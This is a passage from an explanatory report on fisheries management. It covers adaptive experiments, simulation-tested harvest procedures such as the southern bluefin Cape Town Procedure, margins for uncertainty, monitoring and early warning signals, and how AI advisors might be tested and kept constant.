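A probe costs whatever managers give up while they wait for the answer, plus the expense of measuring the result. On the Northwest Shelf, Australia earned about 500,000 dollars a year in fees from the foreign trawlers, and a yearly research survey cost about 300,000. Those sums were small compared with what a trap fishery might earn. Sainsbury lists other features that made the case unusually favorable: the fish were fairly short-lived and so would respond quickly, the trawlers could fish elsewhere, and the government could control who fished where. For many fisheries, Sainsbury writes, closures that large would be neither feasible nor justifiable.

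The risk of an experiment also depends on whether it raises or lowers fishing. If managers allow less fishing than the best estimate supports, they lose some catch, but the fish usually remain in the water for later. If they allow more, they may push the stock past a threshold from which it doesn't return. Suppose a stock's future catches are worth 100 million dollars and a trial of heavier fishing has a 5% chance of destroying it. Before survey costs, the trial's expected cost is 5 million dollars, about as much as the best experiment on the Northwest Shelf was expected to gain.

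Even fishing less can put people at risk. A complete closure in 1989 would have taught managers a lot about northern cod, but coastal towns depended on the fishery and had no other stock that large to fish. Splitting the area limits both kinds of risk, and on the Northwest Shelf it was also the most valuable option. It works less well for a fish that migrates across the whole area, because the two halves then share one stock.

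Sainsbury saw cheaper opportunities to learn in ordinary regulation. An agency that requires a larger mesh in trawl nets so that young fish can escape could introduce the rule in some places before others and compare the results. At the time, some studies suggested that many escaping fish die anyway, so a test could have shown whether the rule worked. Agencies often change mesh sizes, quotas and seasons, but Sainsbury found that they very rarely consider how to learn from the changes.

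### Why do most programs fail?

Walters, who had helped invent adaptive management, became a stern critic of it. In *Challenges in Adaptive Management of Riparian and Coastal Ecosystems* (1997), Walters reviewed 25 planning exercises for rivers and coasts. Only seven had led to large experiments, and only two of those experiments had a sound statistical design. In *Is Adaptive Management Helping to Solve Fisheries Problems?* (2007), Walters counted more than 100 attempts. Most never led to an experiment, and the few experiments that managers did carry out had serious monitoring problems.

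Westgate, Likens and Lindenmayer (2013), in *Adaptive management of biological systems*, searched the scientific literature and found 1,336 articles that mentioned adaptive management, but only 61 that claimed to practice it. Those 61 articles described 54 projects, 13 of which had published monitoring data to support them. This count misses programs that appear only in government reports, and Walters's first count covers only the cases that one scientist worked on. The two counts miss different kinds of cases, but both found far more planning than experiment.

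Rocha and colleagues are more positive, calling adaptive management successful and widely used in fisheries. This is partly because they define it to include the ordinary cycle in which scientists survey a stock, estimate its sustainable catch and update the estimate the next year. By that definition, Canada was practicing adaptive management on northern cod in the 1980s. Walters wanted managers to treat the policy itself as an experiment, and few agencies have done so.

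Walters (2007) attributes most of the failures to institutions. Agencies lacked the money for extra monitoring, decision makers were unwilling to admit uncertainty, and nobody took on the hard work of leading the program. The earlier paper also describes scientists and managers who saw experiments as a threat to their existing work. To run an experiment, an official has to say publicly that the current policy may be wrong, and then treat some places differently from others, with losses for the people who fish there.

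Other programs start but simplify the system too much. On the Tallapoosa River in Alabama, a hydropower dam sits upstream of a stretch rich in fish and other species. For nearly a decade, federal scientists monitored the river and updated a model used to recommend how to release the water. They had to balance habitat, water temperature, recreation and the dam's revenue. According to Chapman and colleagues, the formal model reduced all this to three river states and four release patterns. People still disagree about how to run the dam.

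The reduction was practical because the standard method needs the probability of moving from each state to every other state, or staying in the same one, under each action. With three states and four actions, that is 3 × 3 × 4, or 36 probabilities. Describing the river by ten indicators, each low, medium or high, would have required 59,049 states and about 14 billion probabilities, far more than anyone could calculate with at the time or estimate from yearly samples. But a three-state model cannot represent a flow that helps one species in spring and harms another in summer.

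Designers of a program for horseshoe crabs in Delaware Bay made the opposite compromise. Red knots, shorebirds that feed there, declined steeply after people began harvesting more crabs in the 1990s. The proposed program tracked both species and allowed more choices, but it compared only two models of how the species interact. If both models are wrong, managers can't discover this by updating the weights they give each one.

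Better models might not have settled the dispute over the Tallapoosa either. Monitoring reduces uncertainty about the river, but it doesn't determine whose use of the river should come first. Anglers, boaters and the power company can agree on how the fish will respond to a release and still want different amounts of water. Chapman and colleagues also warn that the managers who run such programs leave and that the goals can change over time.

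### What would an AI advisor change?

AI could make modeling much cheaper. An agency that could afford four models might compare hundreds, and update them all on the day the survey data arrived. Chapman and colleagues suggest that a program trained by reinforcement learning (RL) could handle a river with many more states and actions than the Tallapoosa model, because it doesn't need the full table of probabilities. AI could also compare thousands of possible experiments, as Sainsbury did for a handful, to find the one for which the rival models' predictions differ most.

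Adding more models doesn't add evidence for choosing between them. Managers get one count a year whether they compare two models or 200, and in a large set some wrong models will fit a short record by luck. When every model in the set predicts poorly, an AI system might suggest what is missing. But if it builds a new model to explain the counts the others got wrong, that model will naturally fit those counts, so managers still have to wait for new surveys to test it.

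An RL program experiments in a simulator during training, so its experiments cannot teach it anything new about the real fish. In use, it normally stops exploring and follows the strategy it learned. Chapman and colleagues compare this to managers' preference for passive learning when the stakes are high. If the program kept learning in the real fishery, its experiments would carry the same costs and dangers as a manager's. Chapman and colleagues ask how anyone could meaningfully oversee such a program, since the strategy officials approved one year might change the next.

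The institutional obstacles that Walters describes would mostly remain. Cheaper modeling might free some money for surveys, but someone still has to send out the boats, admit the uncertainty and persuade fishers to accept a closure. An AI advisor could update Sainsbury's models of the Northwest Shelf in seconds, but managers would still have to wait for the ecosystem to respond. In those models, sponges and similar animals take 6 to 10 years to grow to 25 centimeters.

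## Can it be agreed in advance when advice will be followed?

Managers have to set a catch limit before they know how a stock will respond, and every new survey gives someone a reason to dispute it. A management procedure lets them argue most of this out in advance. Governments, scientists and fishing companies agree on the data, the goals and a formula for setting the limit, and test the formula in simulation. They then follow its results for several years, even when they dislike them. For southern bluefin tuna, this arrangement replaced years of deadlock. But the tests cover only the problems someone thought to include, and governments can still ignore what they agreed to.

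### A formula for whales

The International Whaling Commission (IWC) paused commercial whaling in the early 1980s, partly because scientists could not calculate safe catch limits with the methods they had. According to Hammond and Donovan (2024), a replacement method took eight years to develop, and the commission adopted it in 1994. Its designers looked for a formula whose catch limits would be safe even if estimates of whale numbers were poor, rather than trying to remove the uncertainty in those estimates.

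The commission has never used the formula for commercial whaling, because its moratorium continues. Norway uses a version for its minke whale hunt. *Simulation trials for a re-tuned Catch Limit Algorithm* (Aldrin, Huseby and Schweder, 2006) describes how scientists tune it by adjusting the settings until a simulated whale population ends up at a chosen size after 100 years of hunting.

The procedure also lowers whalers' catch limits when information is missing. Butterworth (2008), in *Some Lessons from Implementing Management Procedures*, explains that more precise surveys lead to larger limits. If too many years pass without a survey, the limits shrink each year.

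South Africa has more practical experience. By 2008, scientists there had used management procedures for over 15 years to recommend catches of hake, sardine and anchovy. Since the late 1990s, officials had changed a recommendation only when new scientific information justified it. Butterworth suggests that officials left the size of the catch to the scientists because they were busy with a dispute over who should hold fishing rights, rather than because of the quality of the science. As that dispute wound down, some people who had lost out began looking for other ways to get a share, and a temporary increase in the total allowable catch (TAC) seemed to be under consideration.

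### How the simulation test works

Management strategy evaluation (MSE) begins with a set of simulated fisheries that all fit the past data but differ in things nobody knows, such as how fast the stock grows. In every simulated year, a computer generates a survey result with realistic errors. The harvest rule turns that result into a catch, the simulated fleet takes it, and the next survey samples the remaining fish. The rule never uses the true size of the stock, and any error in one year's catch changes the stock the rule is applied to the next year.

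Suppose a stock starts at 100,000 tonnes. In the productive version of the fishery, the fish left after each season grow by 15% a year, up to a maximum of 150,000 tonnes, and surveys are accurate. In the unproductive version, they grow by only 5%, and every survey is 20% too high. Managers compare three rules over ten years:

| Rule | Final stock, productive | Final stock, unproductive | Total catch, productive | Total catch, unproductive |
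|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catch 10,000 tonnes every year | 150 | 31 | 100 | 100 |
| Catch 10% of the survey estimate | 141 | 45 | 117 | 86 |
| Catch 10%, but only 5% if the estimate is below 100,000 tonnes | 141 | 72 | 117 | 65 |

The results are in thousands of tonnes. If managers require the stock to stay above 40,000 tonnes in both versions of the fishery, they must reject the fixed catch. The other two rules meet that requirement, so managers can choose between a larger catch and a larger stock. They can make both decisions without determining which version is correct.

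The answer depends on how long the test runs. After 20 years in the unproductive version, the simple 10% rule leaves only 21,000 tonnes and fails too. Real tests also include random good and bad years, and analysts repeat each test many times, so the requirement is stated as a probability. For Antarctic krill, the chance of the spawning stock falling below 20% of its typical unfished size within 20 years must not exceed 10%.

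People still have to choose the requirement and the simulated fisheries. Butterworth found that in South Africa the argument shifts to these choices. Fishing companies and conservation groups vigorously contest the set of simulations because it largely determines catches for the next few years. Organizers there set deadlines for settling the data and then the simulations, and nobody may reopen a step after its deadline. But the first two deadlines often slipped, which left less time to compare rules.

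### How southern bluefin tuna got a catch limit

Southern bluefin is a long-lived and valuable tuna that several countries fish. The Commission for the Conservation of Southern Bluefin Tuna (CCSBT) struggled for almost a decade to agree on a total allowable catch. It attributes this to uncertainty about the stock, conflicting views on how to resolve that uncertainty, rival assessment methods and the lack of an agreed way to turn advice into a catch limit.

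The commission adopted its first procedure in 2005, but soon afterward learned that fleets might have substantially underreported their past catches. Kurota, Hiramatsu and colleagues recount in *Developing a management procedure robust to uncertainty for southern bluefin tuna* (2010) that the scientists had to start again almost from the beginning. Testing a rule in many simulated fisheries offers little protection if the simulations all rely on the same false catch records.

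In 2011 the commission adopted a second procedure, named after Bali. *A scientific alternative to moratoria for rebuilding depleted international tuna stocks* (Hillary, Preece and colleagues, 2015) describes it as the first comprehensively tested procedure for an internationally managed tuna stock and presents it as an alternative to closing the fishery. Its successor, the Cape Town Procedure, has guided TACs since 2021. The change was necessary partly because the commission had ended the aerial survey of young tuna that the Bali formula relied on.

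The Cape Town formula uses three kinds of data. The first is the catch rate of Japanese longline boats. The second is an estimate of two-year-old fish from genetic tagging. Scientists take a tiny tissue sample from each of several thousand young tuna and release them, then look for the same DNA in the next year's catch. If they tag *T* fish, later sample *S* fish and find *R* matches, the estimated number of fish is

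$$
N = \frac{T \times S}{R}
$$

In 2016 they tagged 2,952 fish, sampled 15,389 and found 20 matches, which gives about 2.27 million two-year-olds. The third kind of data comes from searching the DNA of adults and juveniles for close relatives. The more adults there are, the less likely a sampled adult is to be the parent of a sampled juvenile.

Each kind of data adjusts the previous TAC:

$$
\text{TAC}_{\text{new}} = \text{TAC}_{\text{old}} \times (1 + \Delta_{\text{rate}} + \Delta_{\text{adults}}) \times \Delta_{\text{young}}
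$$

Suppose the TAC is 20,000 tonnes and the stock is still well below its target. Catch rates have averaged 10% above the upper of two thresholds, which adds 0.09. Adult numbers are growing somewhat faster than the plan requires, which adds 0.025. If the number of young fish is in its normal range, the last term is 1 and the TAC rises to 22,300 tonnes.

Suppose that young fish average 800,000, which is 20% below the lower threshold of one million. With the CCSBT specification's settings, the last term becomes 0.8 to the power of 1.5, or about 0.72, and the formula gives about 16,000 tonnes. An average 20% above the upper threshold would raise the TAC by less than 5%, so the formula reacts about six times as strongly to a shortage of young fish as to an abundance.

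The procedure sets the TAC for three years at a time and limits each change to 3,000 tonnes, so in the second case the TAC would fall only to 17,000 tonnes. Changes smaller than 100 tonnes do not take effect. Fishing companies value these limits because they can plan around them.

CCSBT's *Bali Procedure (2011-2020)* reports that the spawning stock grew from about 5% of its original size in 2010 to about 20% in 2020. But the 2020 assessment, which measured the stock's capacity to reproduce, put the 2009 low point at 10%, so by that measure the stock doubled rather than quadrupled. The 2026 assessment puts it at 28% (range 21 to 37%). The goal was a 50% chance of exceeding 30% by 2035, and projections now show the stock meeting that goal by 2028.

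The procedure probably deserves only part of the credit, because scientists had already pressed for large cuts in 2006 and 2009, before it existed. Its effect on the negotiations is clearer. Mongabay's *Indonesia falls short in bid to increase its share of southern bluefin* (2025) describes countries arguing over how to divide the TAC rather than its size. The TAC is 20,647 tonnes for 2026 and rises to 23,647 tonnes for 2027 to 2029, the largest increase the procedure allows.

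### When can managers set the rule aside?

Butterworth compares a management procedure to an autopilot, which needs a pilot who can take over in conditions it was not designed for. But the power to intervene also lets people change results they dislike. Procedures therefore define "exceptional circumstances" in which managers may depart from the formula. Under the Atlantic tuna commission's rules for Atlantic bluefin (ICCAT 2023), members "shall" adopt the total allowable catch given by the formula unless the commission's scientists identify such circumstances.

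CCSBT's *Metarules for the Cape Town Procedure* gives examples of problems that could justify departing from the procedure's advice, because nobody could list them all. A catch rate or tagging estimate may fall outside the 95% range from the simulation tests. Data may be missing, catches may exceed the total allowable catch, or scientists may learn something important about the fish. The commission's scientific committee checks for these problems every year. If it finds one, it judges how serious it is and advises the member governments, which decide what to do.

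Some alarms are inevitable. If three independent data sources each have a 5% chance of falling outside their range, at least one will do so in about one year out of seven, even when the simulations are right. The scientific committee therefore needs to separate finding an exceptional circumstance from changing the TAC. So far it has always kept the formula's TAC in the cases that CCSBT's documents describe:

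| Year | Problem | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Very few young fish in the aerial survey, at the edge of the tested range | Further analysis |
| 2019 | Unusually high catch rate for 2018 | A new way of calculating the index, adopted in 2022 after more tests |
| 2020 | No tagging, because of poor fishing and the pandemic | The formula ignores the missing year |
| 2025 | Governments had cut funding for tagging | A call to restore the program |
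| 2026 | Very high catch rate for 2025 | None to the TAC |

In 2012 the scientists had a good reason to wait, since they had already tested the Bali formula with runs of poor recruitment. The decisions of 2025 and 2026 are harder to defend. Preece, Davies and Hillary (2025), in *Evaluation of exceptional circumstances*, report that the Japanese catch-rate index, the main reason the formula recommended a larger TAC, had reached its highest level since it began in 1969. But Japanese boats now fish in fewer places, so a statistical model has to estimate catch rates for the places they no longer visit. It estimated high rates there in 2022, 2023 and 2024. The same kind of gap in the data had caused the misleading value for 2018.

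Preece and colleagues recommended further review of the index but no change to the TAC, and the committee agreed. The next year the committee found that the new catch rate was an exceptional circumstance. According to CCSBT, it kept its advice because the trend was positive and the risk to the stock was therefore low. That reasoning is partly circular, since the scientists had questioned the accuracy of the trend. Commercial catch rates from a fleet that concentrates on the best grounds also misled the scientists who assessed northern cod.

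There is better evidence for the decision. The 2026 assessment, which uses genetic data as well as catch rates, estimated that fishing was at 55% of the rate that would produce the maximum sustainable yield. Recent tagging estimates were also well above the level that would trigger a cut, so the higher TAC is probably not dangerous. Keeping the TAC at 20,647 tonnes until the procedure's scheduled review in 2027 would still have been more cautious, but would have meant forgoing up to 3,000 tonnes of catch a year.

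CCSBT has not agreed in advance how large a change to make when the committee sets the formula aside. If the risk is that the TAC is too high, the formula's figure becomes a maximum and the cut must be "at least an x% change". Scientists choose *x* after an urgent new assessment. The governments could then return to the kind of argument the procedure was meant to end.

South African sardine had a more complete fallback rule, which scientists tested along with the main rule. The main rule normally limits how far the TAC can fall in a year. Below a fixed stock size, that limit no longer applies and the TAC falls with the square of the biomass, so a stock at half the threshold size gets a quarter of the threshold TAC. Sardine numbers can change so fast that managers would not have time to negotiate a response.

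### How much margin for error?

Many fisheries have no fully tested procedure, but managers can still agree on margins for error in advance. One kind uses a limit reference point, a stock size below which recruitment may suffer, such as the limit of Canada's critical zone. Scientists in the Northeast Atlantic add a higher, precautionary level to allow for errors in estimating stock size, so a stock estimated to be at that level is very likely to be above the limit.

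The United States puts a margin on the catch. Scientists first estimate the overfishing limit, the catch that would result from fishing at the highest sustainable rate. They then recommend a lower catch to allow for scientific uncertainty, and the regional council may not exceed their recommendation. In a common method, the council chooses the chance of overfishing it will accept, which federal guidelines cap at 50%. The recommended catch is

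$$
C = L\,e^{z_p\,\sigma}
$$

where *L* is the estimated overfishing limit, *σ* is the typical size of its error on a logarithmic scale, and *p* is the accepted chance of overfishing. The number *z* is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share *p* of the curve below it, so it is negative when *p* is under 50%.

If the limit is 10,000 tonnes, *σ* is 0.5 and the council accepts a 45% chance of overfishing, then *z* is −0.126 and the catch is about 9,400 tonnes. If the council accepts a 40% chance, the catch is about 8,800 tonnes. If the estimate is twice as uncertain, with a *σ* of 1, the catch at 40% falls to about 7,800 tonnes. Greater uncertainty leads to a smaller catch, as in the whaling procedure.

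The calculation assumes that the estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. A 6% margin would not cover even the 11.5% average overestimate that Edgar and colleagues found. Managers can correct for a known bias, but a margin based on random error may be far too small if the bias is unknown, as it was for northern cod in 1987.

Margins also change when scientists revise their understanding of the stock. Over the years, they have raised and lowered their estimates of how quickly South African sardine die of natural causes. Falling below a given size is less alarming in a stock that fluctuates more on its own, so scientists have had to adjust the acceptable risk repeatedly. These adjustments may be correct, but an agreement restrains managers less than it seems to if its safety limit keeps changing.

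Governments can also set quotas above the advice, even when they have agreed on a harvest rule. Norway and Russia's rule for Barents Sea cod led to advice of 269,440 tonnes for 2026, but the quota was 285,000 tonnes, about 6% more, although the stock was below its precautionary level. Howell, Aune and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Russian Norwegian Arctic Fisheries Working Group (JRN-AFWG) Report 2026*, warn that any further quota above the advice could reverse the small recovery they expect. The gap was much wider for Greenland halibut in 2025, when scientists advised a catch of 12,431 tonnes, the governments allowed 19,000, and the fleets took an estimated 20,652. Howell and colleagues blame the stock's decline on this habit of exceeding the advice.

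### What if the tests left out the real fishery?

A rule that passes every simulated test can still fail in a real fishery, because all the simulations may be wrong in the same way. Butterworth reports that exceptional circumstances arose more often than predicted in South Africa's main fisheries. Analysts had based the range of simulations largely on the stocks' past behaviour, and the stocks later moved outside that range.

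Analysts could include more extreme possibilities, but a rule that is safe in all of them will allow smaller catches, and fishing companies will question the choice of those extremes. Butterworth prefers a narrower range that everyone accepts, even if it means more interruptions later. That is reasonable if the annual checks detect trouble early and the stock can recover from a few years of overfishing, but not if the stock could pass a threshold before anyone notices.

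Climate change makes this choice harder, because the past becomes a worse guide to the range. A slow decline in recruitment might also stay within the tested range for years, and the limit on TAC changes adds further delay. Under the Cape Town formula, halving the catch from 23,647 tonnes would take four cuts of 3,000 tonnes. If the first took effect in 2030, the fourth would take effect in 2039. The scientific committee could recommend a faster cut, but only after agreeing that circumstances were exceptional.

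Regular reviews are the main protection against following a rule for too long. CCSBT reviews its procedure every six years and can replace it. More frequent reviews would catch outdated assumptions sooner, but would also give governments that disliked the latest catch limit more chances to renegotiate the formula.

Montealegre-Mora and colleagues point out another weakness of simulation testing, which is that it can compare only the rules analysts thought of, and laws often restrict those to rules based on total biomass. Reinforcement learning (RL) can find candidates that nobody had considered, as it did with the trophy walleye rule. Managers would not have to adopt the network itself, because analysts could write a simple rule that imitates any useful strategy it finds, then test both the rule and the network.

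### Would this work for an opaque AI rule?

Much of the approach would carry over, because MSE doesn't require anyone to understand the rule. The simulation gives the rule data, receives a catch and records what happens to the fish. Carruthers's neural network for Atlantic bluefin went through such a test alongside conventional formulas. The checks for exceptional circumstances would also work, since they compare surveys and catches with their simulated ranges and don't depend on how the rule works.

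Opaque rules need extra checks. Butterworth recommends that a small change in an estimate should never cause a large change in the TAC, because people will otherwise argue endlessly over the estimate. Anyone can see whether a short formula meets this condition. For a network with three inputs, analysts could calculate the TAC for 100 values of each, a million combinations, and look for sudden jumps. They should also withhold some simulated fisheries from the rule's developers, as Carruthers suggested.

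Consent may be harder to obtain for a neural network than for a simple formula. South African scientists moved from procedures that fit a population model toward simpler ones, such as raising or lowering the total allowable catch in line with the recent trend in a survey. They did so partly because people in the industry could easily understand the simpler procedures. A fishing company that has accepted a simple formula can see why a falling survey led to a smaller quota. If a neural network's output leads to the same cut for no apparent reason, the company has more grounds to demand an exception, and officials are less able to justify the cut.

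The protection is weakest when someone changes the rule after the test. Once the governments have chosen a procedure, CCSBT fixes all of it, including how scientists collect and analyze the data. In 2024 the governments cut the budget for genetic tagging, so there will be no estimate of two-year-olds for 2026. The formula can tolerate an occasional missing year, but Preece, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Impacts of changes to the gene-tagging program*, argue that deciding not to collect data, unlike losing some by accident, changes the design that scientists tested. Tagging every other year would amount to a new procedure and require a full new test.

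By that standard, a neural network retrained on new data is also a new procedure, so earlier test results don't apply to it, even if its developers expect it to be better.

This does not rule out every AI system that learns. The Cape Town Procedure fits a small population model to the latest genetic data each time scientists run it, so its estimates change, but the method of updating stays the same and was included in the simulations. Developers could test a self-updating network similarly, by retraining it inside each simulated fishery whenever it would retrain in real life. With 2,000 simulations, seven updates in each and two hours per update, that would take 28,000 hours of computing, or about 12 days on 100 processors.

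A general-purpose language model is much harder to keep constant. Its answer can depend on how someone words the question and which documents they attach, so managers would have to standardize both before testing. They would also need the exact version they tested to remain available for as long as the procedure is in use. If the company that runs the model withdrew that version after a year, managers would need a fallback rule until they had tested its replacement.

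## What must be monitored, and how soon can it show that advice is wrong?

A management procedure can set the rules for catch limits in advance, but the limits may still be wrong. Managers discover such errors through monitoring, which is slow. With a typical yearly survey, a stock that shrinks by 10% a year loses about half its fish before the decline can be distinguished from survey error. Some checks can give an earlier signal, but they can miss serious errors or raise many false alarms.

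### How long does a decline take to show?

Suppose an advisor's catch limits make a stock shrink by 10% a year, and a yearly survey measures it with a typical error of 30%. Scientists can estimate the trend by fitting a straight line to the logarithms of the survey results. On that scale, a 10% decline is a slope of −0.105 a year. After *n* surveys, the standard error of the slope is

$$
SE = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{12}{n(n^2-1)}}
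$$

where *σ* is the survey error, here 0.3. A common rule is to accept a trend as real once it exceeds twice its standard error. After seven surveys, twice the standard error is 0.113, which is still more than the expected slope. After eight it is 0.093, so the expected trend passes the test for the first time. By then 48% of the stock remains.

| Yearly decline | Survey error | Surveys needed | Stock remaining |
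|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30% | 12 | 57% |
| 10% | 30% | 8 | 48% |
| 10% | 15% | 5 | 66% |
| 30% | 30% | 4 | 34% |

Halving the survey error reveals the 10% decline three years sooner, when two-thirds of the stock is left. But halving a random error usually takes about four times as many samples, which is expensive. A steeper decline shows up after fewer surveys, but by then more of the stock is gone.

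An error of 30% is realistic. Sinclair, Gascon and colleagues (1990), in *Consistency of Some Northwest Atlantic Groundfish Stock Assessments*, put survey errors at 30% or more for fish of a single age, though lower for several ages combined. Legault, Wiedenmann and colleagues, in *Data-rich but model-resistant*, used errors of 30% and 40% to simulate the spring and autumn trawl surveys off the northeastern United States. Averaging two such surveys each year would reveal the 10% decline after seven years of surveys instead of eight.

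After eight surveys, the chance of detecting the decline is still only about 60%. It approaches 90% after ten surveys, when 39% of the stock remains. The calculation leaves out the stock's natural ups and downs, which would usually make detection slower.

Managers could act on weaker evidence. If they responded to any decline larger than one standard error, they would expect to detect this decline after five surveys. But a stable stock would trigger that response by chance 16% of the time, compared with about 2% under the stricter rule. Fiorentino (2026) proposes a screening method for new kinds of fishing, which can deplete a stock before regulators respond. The automated part of the method needs at least six consecutive years of landings data, and experts have to judge cases with shorter records.

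### Why must the evidence be independent of the advisor?

These calculations assume that the survey results are raw measurements. Often the available record has already been processed by a model, which can make that model look better than it is.

Suppose a recruitment curve predicts 100 million young fish in each of two years, but the real numbers are 50 million and 150 million. An assessment that gives equal weight to the curve and to an accurate survey will estimate 75 million and 125 million. Anyone who then tests the curve against the assessment will find an error of 25 million fish a year, when the real error is 50 million.

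In *Circularity in fisheries data weakens real world prediction* (2020), Giron-Nava, Munch and colleagues looked for this effect in 134 fish populations with at least 25 years of data. For 53 of them, the recruitment figures came from models that already assumed a relationship between spawners and young. The other 81 had more direct data. Three standard models, including the Ricker model, predicted recruitment from the number of spawners. Their predictions had an average correlation of 0.39 with the figures that came from models, but only 0.13 with the more direct data. A correlation of 0.39 accounts for about 15% of the variation, and one of 0.13 for less than 2%.

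Empirical dynamic modeling (EDM) scored about 0.6 on both kinds of data. Its lead over the standard models is probably overstated, because the team tried every combination of six inputs for EDM and reported the best score, while the standard models used only the number of spawners. That choice does not affect the drop in the standard models' scores, but some of the drop could reflect differences between the fish, because the two kinds of data came from different populations. Some of the "direct" data were also reconstructed from catches by assuming a constant rate of natural death.

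In the California Current study, Storch and colleagues found that models had changed more than just the amount of noise. They tested whether each series was nonlinear, which here means that forecasts improved when they gave more weight to past situations like the present one. They then added random noise to the model outputs and repeated the tests.

| Series | Average correlation of forecasts with outcomes | Share that were nonlinear |
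|---|---|---|
| Commercial landings | 0.26 | 59% |
| Surveys of fish larvae | 0.56 | 43% |
| Stock assessment outputs | 0.67 | 18% |
| Ecosystem model outputs | 0.86 | 15% |
| Assessment outputs with added noise | 0.45 | 18% |
| Ecosystem model outputs with added noise | 0.58 | 14% |

Adding noise back to the models' outputs made them harder to forecast but no more nonlinear. If the models had filtered out only noise, restoring it should have made the outputs resemble the original data, so Storch and colleagues conclude that the models had also removed part of the real dynamics. They recommend wider margins of uncertainty for catch limits and less reliance on long-range forecasts. The comparison is imperfect because landings also depend on prices and fishing effort, and the larval surveys covered a partly different set of species.

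An AI system could create the same problem if one program counted fish in videos, another filled gaps in the record and a third forecast the stock. A good score for the third program might mean only that the programs shared an error. To check them, managers need some data that none of the programs has processed, such as people's counts from a random sample of the videos. A survey can both test an advisor's last forecast and inform its next one, as long as someone records the last forecast before the survey results arrive.

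### Do the estimates keep shifting in one direction?

Scientists can look for one kind of trouble without waiting for another survey. In a retrospective check, they refit the assessment without the latest year of data, then without the latest two years, and so on. They compare each shortened assessment's estimate for its final year with the full assessment's estimate for that year. The average relative difference is called Mohn's rho:

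$$
\rho = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{B_{T-i}^{(T-i)} - B_{T-i}^{(T)}}{B_{T-i}^{(T)}}
$$

*B* is the estimated biomass. Its subscript is the year being estimated, and its superscript is the last year of data used. *T* is the latest year, and *k* is the number of refits, usually five or seven.

Suppose the final estimates of five shortened assessments are 20%, 30%, 25%, 30% and 20% higher than the full assessment's figures. Rho is then 0.25. If scientists expect the pattern to continue, they can divide the newest estimate by 1.25, which would lower an estimate of 100,000 tonnes to 80,000.

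Fisheries agencies have rules for when to make that correction. ASMFC's *Retrospective Pattern Advice Document* (2024), which covers fish along the US Atlantic coast, recommends it when rho is outside set bounds and the corrected estimate is outside the original estimate's 90% confidence interval. The bounds are −0.15 to 0.20 for species that live longer than 15 years, and −0.22 to 0.30 for shorter-lived ones. In other cases, scientists consider further evidence, such as whether the model tends to overestimate the stock.

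One of the document's examples is a fish that lives up to nine years and has a rho of 0.22 for its spawning stock. That is within the bounds, but the recommendation is still to correct the estimate. Earlier high estimates of recruitment had proved too high, and the newest assessment showed the same pattern. The fishery takes mostly fish aged two to four, so an error in estimating recent recruitment would quickly affect the quota.

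Rho is less informative than these precise bounds suggest. The bounds are based on simulations in *Looking in the rear-view mirror* (Whitten, Muradian and colleagues, 2014). That paper found that rho can differ from zero even when the model is correct, and that rho indicates neither the direction nor the size of the error in the latest biomass estimate.

Sinclair and colleagues showed how the check can mislead. In one simulation, fleets began reporting only half their catch in year 11. Assessments then showed the stock growing while it was shrinking, and later refits lowered the earlier estimates. The check had detected a problem, but the original estimates were closer to the truth than the revised ones. In a second simulation, fleets reported half their catch from the beginning. The estimates never shifted, even though they were only half the true stock size.

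The check also needs several years of data. In the seven real stocks that Sinclair and colleagues examined, estimates for the final year ranged from 0.3 to 3.9 times the later figures, and most were too high. After three years, half of the estimates for fish large enough to be at least partly exposed to fishing were within 10% of the later figures. Recruitment estimates took five to six years to get that close.

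Correcting for rho can still be better than the alternatives. Legault and colleagues simulated assessments with strong retrospective patterns caused by missing catch or rising natural deaths. They compared a corrected assessment with simpler methods, many of which set catches from survey trends. No method was best in every case, but the corrected assessment did better than several of the simpler ones. Agencies in the northeastern United States have to name a backup method for each age-based assessment in case reviewers reject it. These results suggest that the agencies should test the backup too, because a simpler method may not be safer.

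Developers could run a similar check on an AI advisor by retraining it without the latest years of data and seeing how its estimates or recommended catches change. Neural networks can also give different answers when retrained on identical data, because training involves chance, so developers would need to repeat the training several times to learn how much variation is normal. Stable answers would not prove the advisor right, as the second misreporting simulation shows.

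### Why recovery slows near a tipping point

Detecting a trend or a retrospective pattern takes years, and a system may pass a threshold before then. Early warning methods look for signs that it is becoming less stable. After a small disturbance, a stable system tends to return to its usual state. Near many tipping points, the feedback that restores the system is barely stronger than the feedback that drives it away, so recovery takes longer. If *y* is the distance from the usual state, then

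$$
\frac{dy}{dt} = -\alpha y
$$

where *α* is the recovery rate. With *α* at 1 per year, half of a disturbance is gone in about eight months. With *α* at 0.1, that takes seven years.

Scientists rarely see one clean disturbance, but they can look for the effects of many small ones. When recovery is slow, each measurement resembles the one before it more closely. The correlation between measurements taken a time Δ apart is

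$$
\phi = e^{-\alpha\Delta}
$$

For yearly measurements, the two recovery rates give correlations of 0.37 and 0.90. The variance also grows, because new disturbances arrive before the effects of old ones have faded.

*From trends to optimized forecasts* (Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues, 2026) explains how a forecaster could extend this trend to predict when a system will tip. For the most commonly studied kind of tipping point, *α*² falls in a straight line to zero if the pressure on the system grows steadily. If *α*² fell from 0.9 to 0.6 over ten years, the line would reach zero in another 20. The prediction can fail if the pressure stops growing steadily, if another part of the system becomes unstable first, or if the system is still too far from the threshold for the straight line to apply.

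Some collapses give no such warning. A large random shock can push a system past a threshold while it is still recovering quickly, and rapid change can outpace its ability to adjust. Slower recovery also does not prove that a collapse is approaching. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes (2026) note in *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* that the same signals can precede smooth, reversible changes.

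### Two experiments on Peter Lake

The best-known field test took place in Peter Lake, a small lake in Michigan. In a study published in 2011, Carpenter and colleagues gradually added largemouth bass to the lake and left neighboring Paul Lake alone for comparison. The bass ate smaller fish, which had been eating the tiny animals that graze on algae, so the change spread through the food web. Warning signals appeared in the algae more than a year before the food web had finished changing.

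This showed that the signals could appear in a real ecosystem, but not that managers could use them to stop the change. Pace and colleagues (2017) tested that in a second experiment, *Reversal Of A Cyanobacterial Bloom In Response To Early Warnings*. They fertilized Peter Lake until the variance and autocorrelation of their measurements passed preset limits, then stopped adding nutrients. According to the University of Virginia, algae growth quickly declined to conditions like those in an unfertilized lake. A third lake, where the fertilizing continued, developed a large bloom. Pace said the warning came more than two weeks before the bloom.

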